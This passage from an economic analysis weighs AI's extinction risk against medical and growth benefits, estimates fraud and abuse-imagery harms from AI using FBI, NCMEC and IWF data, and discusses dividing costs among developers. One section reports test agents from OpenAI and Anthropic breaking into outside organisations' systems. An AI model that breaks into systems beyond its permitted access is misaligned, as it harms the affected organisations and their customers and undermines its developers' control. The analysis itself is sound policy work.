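The largest potential benefit is medical. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If a training run brings forward by one month an advance that prevents 1% of those deaths, it saves 51,000 lives, worth $510 billion at $10 million each. An added extinction risk of about 1 in 160,000 would cancel that benefit. But most people who die are old, so they would gain fewer years than the average person would lose in an extinction. If each person saved gains ten years and the average person would lose 32.5, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 520,000.

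It is hard to say how much of this a frontier run would deliver. Bostrom himself expects systems just short of full general intelligence to have little quick effect on death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. Jones asks in conference slides whether developers could concentrate on narrow AI, such as models for medical research. If a specialised model could produce the same drugs, the benefit of a general model is only what it adds beyond those drugs.

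AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, by designing vaccines or helping to prevent wars. Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction over the coming century at 1 in 6, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. That leaves 6.7 points for everything else, or roughly 1 in 18,000 each month. A run that ended all those other risks a month sooner would justify a fairly large added risk from AI. But Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that AI could equally raise the background risk by helping people design pathogens or by escalating a nuclear crisis. The paper also puts AI's own risk several orders of magnitude above the background risk it could remove, though by Ord's figures, which the paper cites, AI's risk is only one and a half times as large.

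### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones's earlier paper on AI puts growth and extinction into a single calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which became a 2024 article in *American Economic Review: Insights*, starts with a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g, which he sets at 10%, and carries a chance δ of extinction. People should continue as long as

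δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With Jones's $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of $40,000, v is about 6. If δ is 1%, another year of AI costs each person $2,500 in expected loss for every future year of life, and brings $4,000 of extra consumption in each of those years. If δ is 2%, the loss is $5,000 and people should stop at once. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration.

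As people get richer, v rises at a rate that depends on θ, the curvature of utility. When θ is 1 (log utility), v climbs from 6 to 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold. With δ at 1%, people would use AI for 40 years before stopping and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. When θ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption rises only 57%, so they would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

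The rule holds for small changes, so it applies to a single run. At today's v of 6, a permanent rise in consumption of one part in a million, worth about $14 million a year to Americans, offsets an added extinction risk of about one in 6 million. Nobody has measured how much one run adds to consumption, and the part the developer keeps is not an external benefit.

Jones then considers a one-time gamble. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows faster, but there is a chance at the start that everyone dies. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. "Infinite consumption" is his extreme case, in which AI immediately makes people infinitely rich.

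| Curvature (θ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to wellbeing because wellbeing has an upper limit. On the scale that Jones's numbers imply, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth would gradually close part of that gap anyway, and few people would risk their lives to gain the rest.

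A longer life has no such ceiling. Jones discounts future years at 1%, after allowing for births, and the 1% death rate acts as a further discount, so a steady stream of years is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 years in present value. If AI halves the death rate, the stream is worth 1 / 0.015 ≈ 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so people should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the medical gain alone.

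Giving more weight to the future makes this effect stronger. With θ at 2 and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to about 3% for infinite consumption alone, but rises to 91% when the lower death rate is included. Births stay constant in the model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future places enormous value on those extra people.

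There is good reason to distrust the highest cutoffs. At the values of θ that Lashkari draws from studies of the VSL (0.3 to 0.8), Jones's formula assigns infinite value to 10% growth. Jones's planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction, which looks more like a fault in the formula than a guide to policy.

The planner also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently, which could justify more caution. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason: people who care about their descendants can partly insure against their own death by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

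### Why Growiec and Prettner reach a much lower figure

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that takes over economic decisions and may or may not share human goals. In their main example, growth is 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and the discount rate is 3%. With θ at 1, the representative person would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With θ at 2, which they consider realistic, the maximum falls to about one in 100,000, and in many cases the person would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

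Jones's limit at the same curvature is 4.9%, thousands of times higher. Almost all the difference comes from how the two papers value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 2, somebody that rich gains almost nothing from more money, so a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $1.9 billion per year of life, compared with Jones's $250,000. The last row of the table repeats Growiec and Prettner's calculation with a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's paper.

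| Calculation | Acceptable risk, θ about 1 | Acceptable risk, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 45% | 0.001% |
| Growiec and Prettner, with Jones's value of life | 59% | 8% |

So the two papers disagree mainly about how much money people would give up for a year of life, and hardly at all about the economics of AI. Studies of the VSL support a figure near Jones's. The three rows exclude medical gains, which Growiec and Prettner agree would favour the gamble.

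They do add later extinction, which Jones leaves out. An AI may behave well for decades and then pursue a goal that turns out to be lethal. With θ at 2, the representative person would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 379 years after the takeover. With Jones's value of life, the minimum delay is about 85 years.

One of their results can't be right. They report that this person would accept a 30% chance of immediate extinction and another 30% chance at least 1,785 years later. But the same person refuses any immediate risk above one in 100,000, so no delay to the second danger could make the first acceptable.

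People can accept a risk for its benefits and still be willing to pay to reduce it. With θ at 1, the person who accepts a 45% risk would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. So a government that concludes AI is worth having on balance still has reason to charge for the risk.

### What waiting costs and what it buys

Both papers treat the choice mainly as now or never, but the comparison changes if people can learn about the danger first. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may cause serious damage. As Jones summarises it, they find that delay can be best if the costs are partly irreversible. They also find that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption if its potential damage grows with its productivity.

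Suppose a model would bring outsiders $5 billion a year for ten years, but has a 20% chance of doing $200 billion of permanent damage. Releasing it now has an expected net benefit of $50 billion − $40 billion = $10 billion. If a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting has an expected benefit of 0.8 × $45 billion = $36 billion, because the model would be released only if it were safe and would then bring nine years of benefits. Immediate release is therefore $26 billion worse in expectation than waiting, even though its positive net benefit seems to justify a subsidy.

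If the damage instead builds up at $20 billion a year and stops when the developer withdraws the model, immediate release is worth $37 billion, which is more than waiting is worth. For an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, an analyst should therefore include the lost chance to learn in the external cost.

Bostrom argues that for people alive today, long delays usually cost more than they save. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 with it if medicine can keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it raises life expectancy if the risk of immediate death is below

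1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% limit depends on 1,400 years being worth 35 times as much as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. With a 3% discount rate and the full 1,400 years, it would be about 44%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. In most of these cases, the best delay is no more than a few years, and it is longer only if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. He expects research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he often prefers to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or years before full deployment. A charge on deployment would suit that plan better than a charge on training.

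However, his model overstates the harm of short delays. It converts the 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the initial risk is 10% and the death rate is 2.5%, waiting a year is worthwhile if research cuts the risk by at least 2.3 percentage points. At the actual death rate, a cut of 0.7 points is enough.

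The moral assumptions have drawn more criticism than the arithmetic. Bostrom counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as supporting acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will still quote it to argue for haste. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not endorse counting only present people, all things considered, but thinks that view deserves some weight.

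*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. An error in the original code was corrected in August 2025, and in the corrected results a pause is best for some input values.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades, and concedes that the world would forgo beneficial capabilities. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay. To break even on lives, the delay must reduce the risk of extinction by 15 percentage points if superintelligence would have saved all of them, or by 0.15 points if it would have saved 1%.

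### Do developers already bear the risk?

Subtracting the loss that the developer's own owners and staff would bear makes almost no difference to the external cost of extinction risk. The fact that they would die with everyone else is therefore a weak reason to waive the charge, though people sometimes argue for this. A firm's 5,000 employees bear only about 6 cents of every $100,000 of the loss, or 67 cents if each cared about ten relatives and friends as much as about themselves, with no overlap between these groups. A million shareholders would add about $12. Counting 100 million people who own a little of the company through their pensions would raise the share to roughly 1.2%, but managers answer to pension funds for returns, and hardly for whether the savers survive.

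In a better version of the argument, a chief executive who faces a 10% risk of death faces the same risk as everyone else, even though she is only one person. If she also received the same benefits as everyone else and had the same attitude to risk, her purely selfish choice would suit the average person now alive.

But her benefits are different. Suppose she values her own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the usual figure, and expects a run to make her $1 million richer. If she considered only herself, she would accept up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. At that limit, the expected cost to the world would be $82 trillion.

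The leader of a frontier company may also differ from the public in her attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people who run frontier companies are less cautious than average, judging by their past successes, and that competition may push them into gambles they would rather avoid. Even a cautious leader who cares only about her own survival has reason to go too fast, because she will die within decades anyway and loses nothing if later generations never exist. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own lives should accept riskier gambles than is rational for humanity as a whole.

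## How much damage do deployed models already do?

On rough assumptions, fraud committed with AI costs Americans between a few hundred million and a few tens of billions of dollars a year. In 2025, complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI included $893 million in reported losses. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and criminals would have committed many of these frauds without it. An analyst therefore has to estimate both how much fraud involves AI and how much of that fraud would not have happened otherwise.

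### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts reported losses from internet crime in 2025 at $20.877 billion. That year it also labelled complaints involving AI for the first time, according to PPC Land's *ai linked fraud costs americans 893 million fbi reports for 2025*. Analysts applied the label only when the complainant mentioned AI, and found 22,364 such complaints among about a million.

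| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1.4% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
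| Employment fraud | $363 million | about $13 million | 3.6% |
| All complaints, including other types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The shares in the last column probably depend more on how easily victims notice AI than on how often criminals use it. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a company executive and asks an employee for a payment. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), criminals now use chat tools to imitate an executive's style and follow up by phone with a cloned voice. Yet only 1% of losses from business email compromise carry the AI label. An employee who receives a well-written email can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it, whereas a victim of investment fraud may later realise that a celebrity's video endorsement was fake.

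Many victims don't notice the fraud. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, and 78% of them did not know it.

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses that involve AI, although the figure may include some that don't. Someone who paid for a fake AI trading program might mention AI even if a human wrote every message. The $893 million is not a floor for losses that AI caused, since some of these victims would have lost the same money to a fraudster without AI.

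Reported losses also miss part of the harm. In AI-related employment fraud, applicants use fake voices or video in job interviews. The FBI believes many of them want access to the employer's computer network more than money. The damage may come months later and appear in the figures as a data breach, or not appear at all.

The figure for ransomware, which IC3 reports separately from its AI label, is even less complete. IC3 recorded only $32 million in losses from more than 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, one successful attack on a small or medium-sized company costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. If every complaint involved a loss of that size, the total would be $2.9 billion, about 90 times the recorded figure. Some attacks surely cost less or failed, but a gap that large suggests the complaints leave out most of the recovery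 costs.

### Missing losses and double counting

Most fraud victims never report it. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts the cost of online fraud in the United States at about seven times what people reported to the FBI. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives reported scam losses of $15.9 billion and estimates of over $500 billion a year. Multiplying reported AI losses by seven would assume that victims report AI fraud as often as other fraud. They may report it less often, because a convincing deception takes longer to discover, or more often, because people are less ashamed of being fooled by a convincing imitation of a relative's voice.

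Adding up the published categories would overstate total losses because the categories overlap. Suppose a 70-year-old loses cryptocurrency to a fake investment adviser and mentions AI in her complaint. Her loss appears under investment fraud ($8.6 billion), cryptocurrency ($11.4 billion) and AI ($0.9 billion). It also appears in the losses of people aged 60 and over, which AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, puts at $7.7 billion. These four categories add up to almost $29 billion, but total reported losses were $20.9 billion. She may also have told her bank, the local police and another federal agency, so adding different agencies' totals together could count her loss again.

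Annual reported losses from crime doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion in three years, according to Keith Custer, an FBI agent quoted in WMAR's *You’re on a hit list*. He attributes this partly to criminal organisations that now use AI, but adds that some of the rise may be new reporting, so the growth in reported losses may overstate the growth in crime.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many lung cancers smoking causes, because some smokers would have developed the disease anyway. They calculate an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the cause. For crime committed with AI, it is

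attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the share of offenders who use AI, and R is how many times as much harm they do with it as they would without it.

Suppose 100 fraudsters each steal $1 million a year, for a total of $100 million. Then 40 of them adopt AI and steal $1.5 million each, so p is 0.4 and R is 1.5. Those 40 now steal $60 million a year between them, and the other 60 still steal $60 million. The total has risen to $120 million, and the extra $20 million is one sixth of the new total.

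Half of the stolen money in this example involves AI, but AI caused only a third of that half. If an analyst knows how much of the loss involves AI, as the FBI's label tries to show, the calculation is

loss caused by AI = loss involving AI × (R − 1) / R

With R at 1.5, AI caused about $300 million of the $893 million.

The first formula gives a much larger result. Alaska Native News' *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*, a reposted FBI press release, puts losses from internet-enabled fraud at $17.7 billion, out of $20.9 billion for all internet crime. One sixth of the fraud losses is about $3 billion. This is ten times the other result because the example implies that half of the fraud losses involve AI, whereas complaints that mention AI account for only 5% of them.

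The next table applies the first formula to the $17.7 billion with other values of p and R.

| Share of offenders using AI (p) | R = 1.1 | R = 1.5 | R = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% ($0.2 billion) | 5% ($0.8 billion) | 26% ($4.6 billion) |
| 40% | 4% ($0.7 billion) | 17% ($3.0 billion) | 58% ($10.3 billion) |
| 80% | 7% ($1.3 billion) | 29% ($5.1 billion) | 74% ($13.0 billion) |

The formula also assumes that the number of offenders stays the same. If AI lets new people become fraudsters, everything they steal is extra, and the formula leaves it out. Competition between fraudsters makes the formula overstate the damage. If a gang uses AI to take a retiree's savings that another gang would have taken a month later, AI has added very little to total losses, even though the first gang makes much more than before.

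### What evidence could supply p and R?

The 4.5 in the table comes from PC Gamer's *US victims lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime last year says FBI* (2026), which mentions a finding that people fall for AI phishing 4.5 times as often as for phishing by humans. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. The figure measures how often people fall for a message, not how much money they lose. A bank may still block the payment, and the most expensive frauds require weeks of persuasion after the first reply.

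Past losses suggest that an R of 4.5 is too high, at least if 40% of offenders use AI. With those values, AI would account for 58% of losses. If that share applied to all losses reported to the FBI, the 2025 total would have been only $8.7 billion without AI, less than the roughly $10 billion reported three years earlier. That seems unlikely, because cryptocurrency fraud and people's tendency to report losses were growing partly for reasons other than AI. If losses without AI would have been at least $10 billion, p × (R − 1) can't be much more than 1, and the attributable fraction can't be much more than half.

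The complaints provide a little evidence about R. Investment fraud complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of $145,000, compared with $117,000 for cryptocurrency investment fraud in general. The ratio of about 1.2 covers only the loss per victim. According to SecureWorld, criminals use chat tools to hold thousands of personalised conversations at once, so most of the gain may come from reaching more victims. The comparison may also be biased, because people who lose more may look more carefully into how they were deceived.

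A simple comparison between gangs that use AI and gangs that don't would probably overstate R, since the best-organised gangs may adopt new tools first and would steal more even without them. One gang's accounts from before and after it started using AI would be better evidence. Randomised trials could also help if they measured money handed over instead of clicks, though researchers would have to use play money or return any real money.

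To estimate p, investigators could take a random sample of complaints and examine the original messages and recordings instead of relying on what victims noticed. Police could also look for AI tools on the phones and computers they seize from scam compounds. Developers can see how people use their services. Google, for example, published a report in February 2026 on how attackers use AI, according to PC Gamer. But a developer sees only its own customers, not people who run open-weight models themselves, and usually can't see whether a victim paid.

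### Is stolen money a loss to society?

If a fraudster takes $100,000 from a retiree, economists call this a transfer, because the money changes hands without reducing the world's total wealth. An analyst who counts everyone's gains and losses equally would leave most of that $100,000 out of the damage estimate.

One reason to count stolen money as a cost is that most people would reject the idea that a thief's gain makes up for his victim's loss. Another is that a US agency counting only effects on Americans would count the whole amount if the money goes abroad, as much of it does. PPC Land reports that the FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised gangs in Southeast Asia.

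Theft also wastes labour and equipment. If a gang spends $60,000 on staff, phones and software to steal $100,000, society loses whatever useful things those people and machines could have produced. Where gangs compete for the same victims, their spending may rise towards the full amount they steal. Some gangs force trafficked people to work for them, so they spend less than the real cost of the work, which includes what those people suffer.

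AI can move these two measures of damage in opposite directions. Suppose that with AI the gang steals $150,000 but spends only $30,000, because software has replaced most of its staff. Measured by the money stolen, AI has increased the damage by $50,000, but measured by wasted resources, it has reduced the damage by $30,000. The first measure fits the concept of an external cost if the analyst gives the gang's gain no weight.

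Victims get some stolen money back. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of that. An analyst should subtract what victims recover, though the fees and staff time remain a cost.

Financial losses also leave out the effect on victims' health. The same operation that contacted the 3,780 fraud victims has referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention since it began in 2024. If a life is valued at $10 million, a single death would cost more than the roughly $5 million that Americans reported losing in 2025 to "distress scams", in which a criminal imitates a relative in an emergency, often with a cloned voice.

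### Defence and lost trust

Fraud imposes costs even on people who never lose money to it, because precautions take time and equipment. SecureWorld, for example, advises companies to confirm large payments through a second channel, install tools that detect fake audio and video, and treat job interviews as a security risk.

The costs of precautions and lost trust could easily be as large as the losses from fraud. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 million American workers each spend one extra minute a week checking whether a message is genuine. At $40 an hour, their time is worth about $3.5 billion a year, slightly more than the $3 billion of fraud estimated using the attributable fraction. Lost trust is harder to measure. If people stop answering calls from unknown numbers, some of them will miss a call from a hospital, and honest businesses will find it harder to reach new customers.

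Defenders use AI too. PPC Land refers to Google's report that its AI-based defences suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024. A world without AI would have neither the better attacks nor the better defences, so the net effect could be small. If defensive AI prevents a share d of the losses that would otherwise occur, the net share of recorded losses due to AI is

1 − 1 / [(1 + p(R − 1)) × (1 − d)]

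If p is 0.4, R is 1.5 and there is no defensive AI, AI's share of the $17.7 billion in losses is again one sixth. If defensive AI prevents 10% of losses, the share falls to 7%, or $1.3 billion. If it prevents one sixth of losses, AI's net effect is zero.

However, much fraud detection uses older, specialised software that has little to do with frontier models. An analyst estimating the cost of a frontier model should credit the model only with the defences that depend on it.

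### Sexual abuse imagery

Fraud losses are at least recorded in dollars, but the records for child sexual abuse imagery are counts of reports and files, which can be very misleading about AI's part in the harm.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from technology companies and the public. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, 67,000 reports had some connection with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million did in 2025. Most of this 22-fold increase came from Amazon, which sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data for training its AI models. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that all of Amazon's reports concerned already known images of real victims. Amazon had found them by comparing the data with a database of such images.

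The confusion came partly from the reporting form. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that the form had a single checkbox for generative AI. A company that found old abuse images in its training data ticked the same box as one whose model had produced new ones.

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 of the remaining reports involved offenders who possessed AI-made abuse material, made it or tried to make it. In about 7,000 of these, users possessed or generated the material. In another 30,000, users uploaded a file and typed instructions in an attempt to generate it. In the largest group, 145,000, users applied AI to an existing abuse file, but the reports included no typed instructions. A further 133,000 reports mentioned AI without enough detail to show how anyone had used it.

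These reports include only what companies detect, so a company with better detection will report more even if its model refuses every request. Companies also miss a great deal. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has its own analysts assess each image. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These figures imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, as videos became easier to make. In the first half of 2026 the foundation found 6,310 still images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual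 Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That half-year count is still slightly below the implied total for all of 2024, so the trend looks quite different depending on the starting year.

In 2025, 65% of the AI videos fell into category A, the most serious in UK law, compared with 43% of other abuse videos. But among still images, the share in category C, the least serious, rose from 62% in 2025 to 88% in the first half of 2026. This rise indicates that the severity of still images fell, although Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026), a Dutch news report, presents it as a sign of growing severity.

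AI's share of child sexual abuse material depends heavily on whether one counts videos or reports. AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* counts. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* counts 311,610 confirmed reports in total, so fewer than one in 600 contained such material.

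Neither share measures the harm that AI adds. AI can create new victims, as when a classmate uses it to turn an ordinary photograph of a girl into a sexual image. It can also harm existing victims again, when an offender uses it to make new material from old abuse images. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-made material since 2023 and notes that the offender was often someone with direct access to the child. So far in 2026, 420 children in the United Kingdom have asked a removal service to block images of themselves that they believed were faked or altered, more than in all of 2025.

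Sextortion, in which an offender threatens to share sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more, causes some of the worst harm. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after offenders demanded money. It has also seen offenders use AI to make a sexual image of a child who had refused to send a real one, but it doesn't say how many of the deaths involved AI. At $10 million a life, 36 deaths are a loss of $360 million, which is not counted in totals of money stolen.

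Each of NCMEC's 182,000 reports would have to represent $16,500 of harm for them to add $3 billion a year to the total, as much as the estimate for fraud. That value doesn't seem extreme for a crime against a child, but many reports may be about failed attempts, and most of NCMEC's reports concern users outside the United States. There is also a moral objection to putting a dollar value on this harm. Faivre and Cen suggest that harms to people's rights, such as loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. A government that has banned this material doesn't need a dollar value to decide whether to allow it, but it would need one if it wanted a charge on AI models to cover all the harm they do.

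### Break-ins by developers' own agents

AI models have also done damage without any criminal involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The FBI's 2025 figures predate these incidents, and complaints from fraud victims would not measure this kind of damage well.

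The attributable fraction is close to 1 in these cases, since no one was already planning a crime that AI made easier. The main task is to identify everyone who bore a cost. Staff at the affected organisation have to find out what the agents did, rebuild machines, replace passwords and inform customers. The customers then check their own systems. Companies with no connection to the incident may buy extra protection because they fear a similar one.

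Suppose a break-in occupies 50 engineers for four weeks at $5,000 a week each, which costs their employer $1 million. If 10,000 customers each spend two hours changing passwords and checking records, at $100 an hour, they lose another $2 million. If the developer pays the employer $1 million in compensation, the external cost is the customers' $2 million, which an estimate based only on the employer's accounts would omit.

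The developer's own losses, such as delayed products and suspended training, are not external costs, though they give it a reason to be more careful. A break-in may have a small benefit if it exposes a weakness that the victim can fix before a criminal finds it.

Such an incident may also show that AI systems are harder to control than experts had thought. An analyst should then revise the probability of a catastrophe. Adding a separate sum for this danger to the everyday damage would count it twice. Because the break-ins happened during testing, the harm they did is part of the cost of developing the model rather than deploying it.

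### The yearly total

The sources support a rough range for fraud in the United States. Every row of the table uses an R of 1.5, and the last two also use an assumed 40% rate of AI use among offenders. Both values are illustrative, not measured.

| Basis | Losses | Part caused by AI | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention AI | $0.9 billion | One third | $0.3 billion |
| All internet-enabled fraud reported to the FBI | $17.7 billion | One sixth | $3 billion |
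| Online fraud including unreported losses, from TechSpot | $150 billion | One sixth | $25 billion |

The totals include stolen money in full and do not subtract losses that defensive AI prevents. They leave out precautions, lost trust, the cost of recovering from ransomware, abuse imagery, break-ins by AI agents and all damage outside the United States. Including these would raise the total, possibly by several billion dollars, while a large benefit from defensive AI could bring the net figure for fraud close to zero. Billions of dollars a year is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for the harm to Americans before subtracting defensive benefits, but it is little better than a guess.

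Damage of $3 billion is about $9 for each of 340 million Americans, and the range in the table is about $1 to $74 a person. Calculating the damage per token requires the number of tokens used in the same country and year. If Americans used 10^15 tokens in a year, a number chosen only for illustration, $3 billion would be $3 per million tokens. With ten times as many tokens, it would be 30 cents.

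These are average costs, and the next deployment could do far more or far less harm. We can't tell from recorded losses how much a particular model adds, because victims rarely know which model a criminal used.

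## How much of the cost belongs to each developer?

A single harm often depends on several parties. A fraudster with a cloned voice relies on a company that sells the cloning service, a developer that trained the model, a cloud provider that ran the training and a manufacturer that supplied the chips. If any one of them had been missing, the fraud might not have happened. But if three competing developers offer equally good voice models, removing one would have prevented nothing, because the fraudster could have used another.

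How to divide the cost depends on what the shares are for. A charge meant to influence a developer's decision should equal the harm that the decision adds. If the purpose is to divide the bill for past harm, the shares need to add up to the total. When risks overlap or depend on one another, one set of shares usually can't meet both requirements.

### Two developers and three rules

Suppose that developers A and B can each train a model that creates a 1% risk of extinction, and that the risk is 1.2% if both do. Two independent 1% risks would combine to 1.99%, so most of the risk here overlaps, perhaps because the same terrorists could use either model. Counting only American lives, valued at $3.4 quadrillion in total, the combined risk has an expected cost of about $41 trillion.

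| Rule | What each developer pays for | Charge to each | Sum of the charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-added | The risk it adds when the other has already gone ahead | 0.2% ($6.8 trillion) | 0.4% ($13.6 trillion) |
| Stand-alone | The risk it would create by itself | 1% ($34 trillion) | 2% ($68 trillion) |
| Shapley value | The average of what it adds over every order of arrival | 0.6% ($20.4 trillion) | 1.2% ($40.8 trillion) |

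The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the last of these rules in 1953. If A arrives first it adds one percentage point, and if it arrives second it adds 0.2. With v standing for the risk that a group of developers creates,

A's share = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½ × 1% + ½ × 0.2% = 0.6%

The shares always add up to the total, and they reflect differences in care. If A's model alone created a 0.2% risk, B's alone 1%, and the two together 1.1%, A would be charged for 0.15 percentage points of the risk and B for 0.95. But to apply the rule to ten developers, an analyst would have to estimate the risk from each of their 1,023 possible combinations.

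### Changing a decision or sharing a bill

The last-added charge is the marginal external cost of a run when the other developer goes ahead. Suppose A's run is worth $50 trillion to society before subtracting any harm, B's is worth $10 trillion, and each developer can collect the full benefit. If A goes ahead, B's run adds $6.8 trillion of harm, which is less than its benefit, so society is better off with it. B would go ahead if charged that $6.8 trillion, but not if charged its Shapley share of $20.4 trillion, which is more than the run is worth.

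The last-added charge can also let both developers go ahead when neither should. If each run is worth $10 trillion, the two together bring $20 trillion of benefit and nearly $41 trillion of harm. Yet each developer, expecting the other to go ahead, pays $6.8 trillion and still gains. The Shapley charge would stop both. The problem gets worse with more developers. If any one of five would create the same 1% risk alone and the others would add nothing to it, the last-added charge is zero for all five, and nobody pays for $34 trillion of expected harm. So a government that knows each run's marginal external cost still has to compare the industry's total benefits with its total harm.

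The Shapley value is the better rule for sharing a bill because its shares add up to the total. If A and B had to fund a $12 billion compensation scheme in proportion to the risks in the table, each would pay $6 billion under the Shapley value. Last-added shares would raise $4 billion in total, and stand-alone shares would raise $20 billion.

### Parties that need one another

The errors reverse along the supply chain, where the last-added rule charges too much and the stand-alone rule too little. Suppose a $1 million loss required all five of a chip maker, a cloud provider, a developer, a company that deploys the model and a criminal user. The last-added rule charges each of them the full $1 million, for a total of $5 million. The stand-alone rule charges them nothing, and the Shapley value charges each $200,000.

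That equal split depends on how firms organise themselves. If one company runs the cloud, trains the model and deploys it, only three parties remain, and the merged company pays about $333,000 instead of the $600,000 that three separate companies would pay in total. Faivre and Cen warn that if a government taxed everything an AI firm does, such firms might instead split into several specialised companies.

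An equal split also ignores who could have prevented the loss. Faivre and Cen argue that a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce. A company that deploys a model can check its customers' identities and block suspicious requests, while a chip maker usually doesn't know which of its chips will be used for fraud. Charging the chip maker would raise the price of computing for everyone and do little to make any particular use safer.

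### Tracing climate damage to oil companies

Climate scientists already divide a shared harm among companies. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates what 111 fossil fuel producers cost the world through extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. Callahan and Mankin run a climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one company's emissions. They use the difference in global temperature to work out how much cooler the five hottest days of the year would have been in each region, and how much richer the region would be as a result.

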